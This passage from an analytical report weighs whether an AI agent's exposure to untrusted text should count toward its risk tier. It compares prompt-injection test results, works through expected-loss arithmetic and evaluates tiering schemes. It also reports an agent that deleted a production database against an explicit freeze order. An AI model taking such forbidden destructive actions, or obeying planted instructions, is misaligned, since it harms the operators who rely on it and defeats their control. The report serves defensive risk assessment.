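Ma and colleagues' results agree in direction with AgentCanary's. Attacks succeeded in at least one of three runs in 51.3% of cases that spread the attack over several turns, 40.9% of cases that put it in one user message, and 13.6% of cases that put it in a file, web page or other tool result. Ma and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to a user's instructions than to tool results, and that OpenClaw adds its own warnings to tool results.

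The agreement between the studies is weaker support than it seems, because both have authors at the Chinese company Ant Group and both got these results on OpenClaw. A quirk of that software could affect both. In *ASEval*, the direct and indirect cases also tended to come from different attack methods, so the gap between 40.9% and 13.6% reflects the method as well as the route.

In OpenAI's figures, by contrast, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times as high. Two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks.

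Much of the contradiction arises because OpenAI and *AgentCanary* define "direct" attacks differently. For OpenAI, they are a user's attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, such as those from the company that runs the agent. In *AgentCanary*, they are mostly requests from a user for something harmful, made either openly or with an invented excuse. A model can be very good at following the company's rules and still be too willing to run a destructive command for a user.

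The two abilities can diverge within a single release. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports steady or better resistance to prompt injection, but also that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An operator who opens an agent to the public would need to worry about both, since some people will plant instructions in text the agent reads and others will make malicious requests directly.

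The choice of model can matter more than the route. In *ASEval*, attacks that used the agent-specific methods to try to send out private data never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4, but succeeded at least once in every case against the smallest Qwen3.5 model. An organisation that switched its mail assistant from one of these models to another could greatly change its risk without exposing the assistant to more untrusted senders.

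Exposure can still matter, but these tables can't be used to rank exposure levels, for example to conclude that web pages are safer than user messages. Each rate applies to a specific combination of route, attack set, model and agent software.

### From success rates to harm

A simple formula separates what the tests measure from what exposure changes. Let N be the number of hostile inputs that reach an agent in a year, q the share of them that succeed, and L the average loss from each success. The expected loss per year is

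N × q × L.

Attack tests estimate the chance that an attack attempt succeeds (q). The agent's access and tools largely determine how much harm a successful attack does (L). Exposure mainly affects the number of attempts (N), though an attacker who can try often and see the replies may also raise q.

Suppose two companies run the same mail assistant, each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding (q), and each success loses the company €10,000. One company accepts mail only from known suppliers and receives two hostile messages a year, so its expected annual loss is €200. The other accepts mail from anyone and receives 500, so its expected annual loss is €50,000. If attackers target neither company, both have an expected loss of zero, however open their mailboxes are. The test results above are consistent with all of these outcomes because none of the tests measures N, the number of hostile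 messages.

TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working system.

Disclosed cases can't supply the missing number either, because a count of attacks on exposed agents is informative only if one also knows how many exposed agents suffer no harm. The problem is severe because 98% of the products Adversa AI scored combine untrusted input, private data and external communication. Even if the combination made no difference, about 98 out of 100 incidents would be expected to involve such products.

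Researchers' choice of targets adds to the bias. An outside researcher can buy a subscription to Copilot or file a report on GitHub, but can't examine a payroll agent behind a company's firewall. If someone inside the company manipulated that agent, the company might never disclose the incident. Public collections would therefore contain mostly attacks on exposed agents even if closed agents came to harm just as often.

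Comparing incident rates without adjustment could also make exposure look less dangerous than it is, because sensible operators protect exposed agents better. For instance, GitHub by default filters what agents read in public projects but not in private ones. If such precautions work well enough, public-facing agents might have no more incidents than private ones, even though removing the precautions would bring the incidents back.

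The bias can also run the other way. A start-up that lets anyone message its agent may also give the agent too many credentials and keep poor logs. Because attackers look for money, a bank's portal for vetted suppliers, at level 3, may attract more skilled attacks than a hobby project's bug tracker at level 5.

Many failed attacks leave no obvious trace. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided an unsafe outcome on more than 95% of the tasks with planted instructions, but it showed clear awareness of the attack on only about 3% to 11% of them, depending on the style of instruction. It usually carried on with the user's task. An operator who relies on the agent to report attacks would miss nearly all of them and might conclude that there were none.

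The evidence strongly supports distinguishing agents that read some untrusted input from agents that read none. Outsiders' text has hijacked commercial products through email, bug reports and web pages, and attacks still sometimes succeed in many tests of recent models. The evidence for the finer steps of an exposure scale is much weaker. Given how attacks work, it is plausible that a level 5 agent comes to more harm than a level 3 agent with the same powers, but these cases and tests don't measure that difference.

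### What a proper test would need

The missing evidence is a comparison of incident rates among agents that differ in exposure but have the same model, tools, data, task and safeguards. A vendor whose customers all use the same mail assistant is best placed to make this comparison, since some of those customers accept outside mail and others don't. The vendor would have to compare customers of similar size and in similar industries, because different kinds of businesses attract different attackers.

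An even better comparison would follow the same agents over time. If a company opens an internal assistant to outside mail in March and changes nothing else, any change in incidents after March is easier to attribute to exposure. A company with several offices could choose at random which offices' assistants to open first, so that a general rise in attacks during the year would affect both the opened assistants and those still closed to outside mail.

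Serious incidents are probably rare, so the comparison would have to be large. Let r₁ and r₂ be the yearly incident rates per agent in the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

years of operation, added up over all its agents. If closed agents have one incident per 1,000 agent-years and open ones have three, each group needs about 7,800 agent-years. A company with 50 agents would have to wait for centuries. A vendor with 10,000 customers in each group could have an answer within a year, provided that customers reported their incidents.

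They would also have to agree on what counts as one. Counting only thefts would yield very few cases, while counting every suspicious email would mainly measure spam. It would be sensible to record every action that an agent took because of an outsider's text and without its operator's authorisation, along with the resulting loss. Recording failed attempts as well would let the vendor estimate N and q separately, but would require searching the agents' inputs, since agents seldom report attacks.

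Decoys could provide some of the answer sooner. A researcher could set up agents that look alike and have access only to invented data, then vary who can write to them and whether a message starts them automatically. One might accept messages only from verified users who log in, another might read a public mailbox when a person asks it to, and a third might respond to every submission on a public form. Counting the hostile messages each received would give a direct estimate of N at different exposure levels, including the step from level 4 to level 5, which the four documented cases do not test. However, attackers who choose victims for the value of their data might ignore the decoys, so the results would be more informative about indiscriminate attacks than about targeted ones.

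## Should exposure help set an agent's risk tier?

The argument for counting exposure takes four steps:

1. An agent's risk depends on how likely harm is as well as on how severe it would be.
2. If two agents have the same powers, the one that more untrusted people can reach is more likely to suffer a successful attack.
3. Tiers based on task importance or autonomy don't record who can reach the agent.
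4. Such tiers therefore misrank some agents.

Few people dispute that risk depends on likelihood, and NIST, the EU AI Act and IMDA all define it that way. An agent that takes some untrusted input is certainly more likely to be attacked than one that takes none. Further exposure plausibly raises the likelihood more, but nobody has measured this. Most published tier schemes leave out exposure to untrusted input, though IMDA's framework and Anthropic's internal review include it.

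A worked example shows what misranking means. Adding M, the yearly loss from an agent's own mistakes, to the expected loss from attacks gives

M + N × q × L,

where N is the number of hostile inputs, q their success rate and L the loss per success. Suppose the payroll agent has a 5% yearly chance of a failure that costs €800,000, so M is €40,000. No outsider can write to it, so N is zero. The issue-sorting agent's mislabelled reports cost only €2,000 a year, but a hijacker could use its credential to do €400,000 of damage. If one hostile report in a thousand succeeds, each one adds €400 to the expected loss.

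With 300 hostile reports a year, the issue-sorting agent's expected loss is €122,000, about three times the payroll agent's. With 20, it is €10,000, a quarter of the payroll agent's. The two losses are equal at 95 reports. A ranking by task importance always puts the payroll agent first, which is correct only when there are fewer than 95 hostile reports a year.

The argument shows that misranking can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't show that exposure belongs in the tier, because counting exposure could misrank other agents or add burdens that outweigh the benefits.

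### How the existing schemes rank the four agents

| Scheme | Payroll | Issue sorting | Website question-answering | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level exposure scale | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| EU AI Act | Minimal risk | Transparency | Transparency | High-risk |
| AWS scope | 4, if nobody approves payments | 4 | 1 | 1, if a recruiter starts it |
| NVIDIA level | 1 or 2 | 3, if it chooses its own steps | 0 or 1 | 1 |
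| ARC tier | 3 | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Stanford | High, internal | Probably high, external-facing | Probably moderate, external-facing | High, internal |
| Meta's Rule of Two | May run unsupervised | Needs supervision or fewer powers | May run unsupervised | Depends on how people use the ranking |

The issue-sorting agent is weaker evidence for the argument than it first seems. ARC and Stanford both rate it high regardless of who writes the reports. Only the EU AI Act gives it a light category, and the Act is not meant to protect code.

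An internal mail assistant, the kind of agent that EchoLeak affected, is a better test. It is in AWS's lowest scope, and it can stay in ARC's Tier 2 even after the company lets it read mail from anyone. Rating autonomy can make up for not rating exposure when an exposed agent also acts by itself, but not when it reads strangers' text and only answers.

Meta's rule errs in the other direction by letting the payroll agent run without supervision, although a mistake could leave a whole staff unpaid. Meta designed the rule only for prompt injection, so it is not a complete risk classification.

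### Attackers choose valuable targets

Multiplying likelihood by harm works well for earthquakes, because they are no more likely to strike where buildings are expensive. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula of this type that guided the protection of US infrastructure against terrorism. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting loss. Cox found several flaws, including that the formula ignores correlations between the three. Attackers prefer targets where success would do the most damage, so threat rises with consequence.

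Suppose a company has 100 equally exposed agents. One guards data worth €1,000,000 and the other 99 guard data worth €10,000 each. A single attacker will attack one agent and is sure to succeed. An assessor who gives every agent a 1% chance of being the target calculates an expected loss of €19,900. An attacker who knows where the most valuable data is will target that agent, and the company will lose €1,000,000, about fifty times the assessor's estimate.

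Attackers may also respond to the ranking. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the defender's analysis and try whatever it rates as most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking come true.

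Keeping the ranking secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two places, such as port cities. An attack on A has a 30% chance of success, an attack on B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender's budget can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 in one place or to 200,000 in each. If the attacker can learn nothing more beforehand, B is the obvious target. Protecting B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 from splitting the budget.

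Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Protecting B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget saves 576,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula doesn't include. An attacker who can send test messages to a public-facing agent and read its replies has a similar advantage over the agent's owner.

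These are serious objections to a score that multiplies an estimated chance of attack by the importance of the task. They are weaker objections to using exposure, which describes who can write to an agent rather than predicting who will attack it. Attackers choose their targets, but they can only use planted text against agents they can reach.

Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who can't know the attack probabilities list all those consistent with the evidence, then choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For a payroll agent that reads only the finance team's records, the chance of an attack through a stranger's text stays near zero whatever attackers know. For an agent that anyone can email, that chance could be anything up to 100%. This reasoning favours assuming that somebody will attack any agent strangers can write to, and setting the agent's tier by what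 the attacker could gain.

An attacker's potential gain depends on what the agent can access, and it can be far out of proportion to the importance of the agent's task, as the issue-sorting agent's credential shows. Low exposure also protects an agent less when attackers have more to gain, because someone who badly wants the payroll money can reach the agent by first breaking into a finance employee's account.

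### Almost every agent on the market is exposed

If all agents read text from strangers, asking whether an agent does so won't help anyone decide which ones need the most attention. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, the report on Adversa AI's survey, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) come close to saying that all agents do. They divided 100 agents into ten classes, such as coding agents and customer-service agents, and found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the agents, including every agent in eight of the classes. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data-engineering agent.

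The question is nearly useless for comparing two of those products. If a buyer picks two of the 100 at random, there is about a 4% chance (2 × 98 / 4,950) that only one has the combination. Similarly, a top tier containing 98% of a company's agents wouldn't help the company set priorities.

The figure needs some care, though, because Adversa AI is a security vendor and has an interest in a high number. The report also describes the third element of the trifecta as outbound action in its summary but as the ability to execute tools in its detailed findings. An agent that can query an internal database but can't send anything out meets only the second description.

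More importantly, the survey covers finished commercial products as vendors ship them, so it would not include a payroll agent that a company built for itself. Neelou and colleagues themselves advise buyers to score each agent twice, once as shipped and once as configured, because the results can differ widely.

A scale with several levels separates agents better than a yes-or-no question. If 100 agents were spread evenly over the five exposure levels, two random ones would be at different levels 81% of the time. Nothing suggests that real agents are spread so evenly, and many are probably at levels 4 and 5. The best-supported distinction is between some untrusted input and none, but it separates few commercial products. The finer levels could separate many more, though little evidence supports them.

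Neelou and colleagues prefer to ask whether an agent executes tools and, if so, whether it does so in a sandbox. They report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in their blast radius scores, which estimate how much damage a hijacked agent could do. That figure is high partly because the ability to run code makes up a fifth of the score in Adversa AI's method, and file and network access, which often come with it, make up another 35%. Still, the two questions are easy to answer, and a company with hundreds of agents could use them to decide which ones to examine first.

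### Agents also do harm without an attacker

Neelou and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a production database despite an explicit order to freeze changes. It failed to identify that it could undo the deletion. They call this the clearest real-world loss among coding agents, and no outsider was involved.

An attack and a mistake can have the same result. The false stock report in OWASP's warehouse scenario came from an attacker, but IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. IMDA also warns that agents with different goals can work against each other, as when a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent blocks them.

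Agents also often caused harm without an attacker in AgentCanary's tests. If most losses come from agents' own mistakes, an organisation that concentrates on strangers' messages is misdirecting its effort. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much loss comes from mistakes and how much from attacks.

In the formula for expected loss, this is the term M, which doesn't depend on exposure. The objection therefore rules out replacing importance or autonomy with exposure, and it shows that low exposure should never lower a tier. But the other term still adds to the expected loss of an agent that makes damaging mistakes and also reads strangers' messages.

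Some safeguards work against attacks and accidents alike, which makes it easier to address both. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the measures it recommends against attacks may also prevent accidental harm. An agent without permission to delete a live database can't delete it by mistake or on a hijacker's orders. But filters for planted instructions don't help when an agent misunderstands its owner.

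Neelou and colleagues report that confirmed real-world attacks cluster in the supply chain (connectors, add-on marketplaces and software packages), while prompt-injection attacks have mostly occurred in laboratory demonstrations. An exposure rating that considered only incoming mail and web pages would miss the route with the most confirmed losses.

### A new connection can change the tier

Neelou and colleagues describe how people keep adding connectors and special cases to an automated workflow until, after some months, nobody understands the whole. They call this "graph drift". If one of the new connectors reads a public form, the workflow moves to the top of the exposure scale, perhaps without anyone noticing. A tier that depends on exposure could change every few weeks, and people can't plan audits or approvals around a tier that changes that often.

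Access and autonomy also change over time, however. A new connector often gives an agent access to more data, and one changed setting can remove an approval step. ARC already calls for reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, and describes its result as only a snapshot. It also gives a group of linked agents the highest tier of any member, so connecting one more agent can already raise the tier of all the others.

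Reassessing agents as their connections change takes substantial work. A company with 200 agents that each gain one connection a month would need 2,400 reviews a year. It could reduce that number by reviewing only changes that let a new group of people write to an agent. If one new connection in twenty did so, the company would need 120 reviews a year.

A fixed ceiling would make the tier more stable still. The owner declares the highest exposure the agent may have, such as reading mail only from contracted suppliers, and software outside the model blocks anything beyond that. The ceiling determines the tier, so the tier changes only when someone asks to raise the ceiling. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* proposes something similar for autonomy. Each decision about how independently an AI may act gets an expiry date and a list of events that reopen it. The expiry date prompts a review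 even if nobody has reported a change.

A ceiling could help with legal categories too. A provider that doesn't yet know what its customers will connect could state in its instructions that the system is meant only for closed channels. A customer who opened the system to the public would have to reclassify it, much as the EU AI Act already makes customers responsible when they change a system's purpose.

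### More robust models could make exposure matter less

Tests show that newer models follow planted instructions much less often than older ones. If the trend continues, a stranger's email may eventually be no more dangerous to an agent than a colleague's, and a tier based on that difference would be out of date.

Better models lower q, the share of attacks that succeed. If q falls from 0.1% to 0.01% in the worked example, the issue-sorting agent's expected loss matches the payroll agent's at 950 hostile reports a year instead of 95. A quiet project might never get that many, so exposure would no longer be a reason to put its agent in a higher tier. A popular project might get far more, especially since attackers can use AI to write their messages.

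Neelou and colleagues consider the problem permanent because no classifier reliably separates an agent's data from its instructions. This is a bold forecast given how fast attack success rates have fallen. The Frontier Model Forum describes research on prompt injection as still maturing and recommends limits outside the model, which don't depend on whether the forecast is right. Since nobody knows when models will be robust enough, a scheme could state the test result at which exposure stops counting toward an agent's risk tier, or give the criterion an expiry date.

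Even if prompt injection were solved, exposure would still matter for agents that act on what outsiders tell them. A model that never obeyed a planted command would still have to rely on outsiders for facts, such as the account number on an invoice.

### Exposure could determine the safeguards instead

Perhaps the tier should reflect what is at stake, while a separate analysis of possible attacks determines which defences an agent needs. The EU AI Act takes this approach within its high-risk category, where security has to suit the circumstances. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for developing agents. Its critical tier covers important uses such as clinical AI and infrastructure control, and agents in that tier need a formal safety analysis and independent attack tests. Developers also write a threat model, a description of who might attack the agent and how, before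 they start building. The framework has not yet been tested empirically.

Keeping exposure separate from the risk tier is useful because different dangers call for different measures, and a single tier doesn't show which danger put an agent there. An organisation that moves an agent from medium to high because strangers can email it might respond with a board review and a fairness audit, neither of which stops a planted instruction. IMDA treats threat modelling as an addition to risk assessment, used to produce more specific safeguards.

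But this works only if every agent gets a threat model. In many schemes, the tier determines how closely an agent is reviewed. Under AWS's scopes, for example, an internal mail assistant would get the lightest controls, no matter who can write to it. If a low-tier agent needs only a short form and no security review, its exposure may never be assessed.

The disagreement is partly about words. If a company requires supervision for every agent that reads text from strangers and holds a valuable credential, it has created a tier based on exposure and access, even if it doesn't call the rule a tier.

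Whether exposure helps set the tier matters more in law, where each category carries a fixed set of duties. Moving the issue-sorting agent into the EU AI Act's high-risk category would oblige its provider to manage training data and protect fundamental rights, duties that have little to do with a stolen code credential. A separate security duty for exposed agents would fit the problem better. A company can decide what each of its own tiers requires, so it has less reason to keep exposure out of them.

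### Three ways to combine importance and exposure

AWS warns that treating all AI systems alike can put too many constraints on low-risk uses or too little governance on highly autonomous ones. Any rule that adds exposure to an agent's risk classification can also lead to too many constraints or too little governance.

To compare the rules, we score each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the importance of its task and for its exposure. Levels 1 and 2 on the five-level exposure scale score 1, level 3 scores 2, and levels 4 and 5 score 3. The payroll agent scores 3 for importance and 1 for exposure. The issue-sorting and question-answering agents both score 1 for importance and 3 for exposure. The CV-screening agent scores 3 for exposure and also 3 for importance, because its ranking helps decide who gets an interview.

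| Agent | Importance alone | Higher of the two scores | Two-way grid | Exposure counts only with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | High | High | Medium | High |
| Issue sorting | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Website question-answering | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| CV screening | High | High | High | High |

**Taking the higher score** is the simplest rule, and it never lowers the tier of an agent with an important task because its exposure is low. However, it puts all four agents in the top tier, which is too strict for the question-answering agent, since that agent can do very little even if a visitor manipulates it.

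ARC uses the same principle and addresses the objection that it will discourage useful products. Its example is ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which has made clinical work more efficient. ARC argues that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. That is reasonable if few agents get the warning, but nearly every commercial agent will get it if exposure alone is the trigger.

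**A two-way grid** assigns a tier to each combination of importance and exposure. The table adds the two scores and rates a total of 5 or 6 as high, 4 as medium, and 2 or 3 as low. The payroll agent then falls to medium because strangers can't reach it, even though it can still do harm by itself. The designer can correct this by rating every high-importance cell as high.

However, redrawing the grid can't separate the issue-sorting agent from the question-answering agent. Both have low importance and high exposure, so they are in the same cell despite their very different access. If the designer marks that cell as high risk, the question-answering agent gets controls it doesn't need, but if the designer marks it as low risk, the issue-sorting agent lacks controls it does need.

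More generally, grids can give the larger of two risks the lower rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates this with two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The grid rates the first leak as medium because the severity of each spill is negligible, and it rates the second as high. But five ounces an hour is over 52 pounds a week, so the leak with the lower rating spills five times as much.

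The errors are worst when severe events are also rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains an example that Cox constructed with two levels on each side. In it, severity and frequency always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 gets one high rating, so the grid gives it medium risk. Its actual risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 gets two low ratings, so the grid gives it low risk, but its actual risk is 0.135, about twice as much.

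Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a grid on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where the more severe infections were rarer. The grid ranked the real infections sensibly, and the team could produce a wrong ranking only by adding invented cases that followed the same pattern. But some risks in the low-risk category were a thousand times as large as others. They conclude that people should use grids to inform decisions but not to make them.

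A grid for agents would probably run into the same difficulty, because sensible organisations keep their most important agents away from untrusted input. Importance and exposure would then tend to be negatively correlated, as severity and frequency are in Cox's example. A grid is still a good way to start a discussion about which agents to examine.

Counting exposure only when access is present avoids the problem of the shared cell. If an agent has nothing an attacker could use, its tier depends only on importance. If it has private data, credentials or a sensitive system, it gets the higher of its two scores. The issue-sorting agent moves from low to high, and the other three keep the tiers based on their importance.

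Access can have degrees as well. With a score from 1 to 3 for each quantity, the rule becomes

tier = max(importance, min(exposure, access)).

The threat from outsiders counts only as much as the lower of the agent's exposure and access scores, because an attacker needs both a way in and something to take. The issue-sorting agent scores 3 on both, so it is in the top tier. The question-answering agent scores 3 for exposure but only 1 for access, so its importance determines its tier. A mail assistant with an importance of 2 and access to confidential mail stays in the middle tier while it reads messages only from employees or vetted suppliers, but moves to the top tier if the company lets it read messages from anyone.

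Adversa AI gives agents with the lethal trifecta a minimum attack surface score of 4.8 out of 10, which is a precedent for making the effect of exposure depend on an agent's other properties. This minimum has a weaker effect than a change of tier, because the line between a low and a high attack surface is at 5. The technical reason for making exposure conditional, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that the same planted instruction may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent and much more in one with stored credentials and broad access to files.

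The rule also gives owners a reason to reduce what an attacker could take. If the maintainers remove the issue-sorting agent's credential, its access score falls to 1 and its tier returns to low. Under the rule that takes the higher score, removing the credential would not lower the tier, because strangers could still file reports.

### What each method costs when it is wrong

We can use the worked example to estimate roughly what these mistakes cost. Suppose the top tier's controls cost €20,000 a year per agent and prevent 80% of expected losses, while the lower tiers' controls cost nothing and prevent nothing. The top tier's controls are worth their cost for the payroll agent, because they prevent €32,000 of its €40,000 in expected yearly losses. They aren't worth it for the question-answering agent if its expected losses are only €1,000 a year. For the issue-sorting agent, it depends on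 how many hostile reports the agent receives. The CV-screening agent is in the top tier under every method, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The table shows how much each method loses in a year compared with the best possible choice of controls.

| Method | 300 hostile reports a year | No hostile reports |
|---|---|---|
| Importance alone | €77,600 | €0 |
| Higher of the two scores | €19,200 | €37,600 |
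| Two-way grid, as above | €89,600 | €12,000 |
| Exposure counts only with access | €0 | €18,400 |

With 300 hostile reports, classifying by importance alone leaves the issue-sorting agent unprotected. The grid leaves the payroll agent unprotected as well. With no hostile reports, importance alone is the best method, and both methods that put the issue-sorting agent in the top tier waste money on it. The controls are worth their price once there are about 58 hostile reports a year.

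These amounts are invented, and a smaller loss from each hijacking or more expensive controls would favour classifying by importance alone. Whatever the figures, though, over-classifying an agent wastes at most the price of its controls, while the loss from under-classifying it grows with the number of attacks and the damage each one does. Over-classification can still be expensive if a company has hundreds of exposed agents and attackers ignore most of them.

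The main weakness of counting exposure together with access is that many of the agents a company buys could end up in the top tier, since Adversa AI's survey suggests that most commercial products have plenty of both. The company would then need another criterion to distinguish agents within that tier, such as whether an agent acts before anyone can stop it. By Neelou and colleagues' count, 38% of the agents in the survey complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond.

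The rule also depends on an accurate record of access. Neelou and colleagues warn that the main danger with narrow, lightly defended agents is that they can reach more than their owners believe. If someone connects the public question-answering agent to a customer database without recording it, the rule still puts the agent in the lowest tier. Taking the higher score would have put it in the top tier from the start, and someone might have found the connection during the review.
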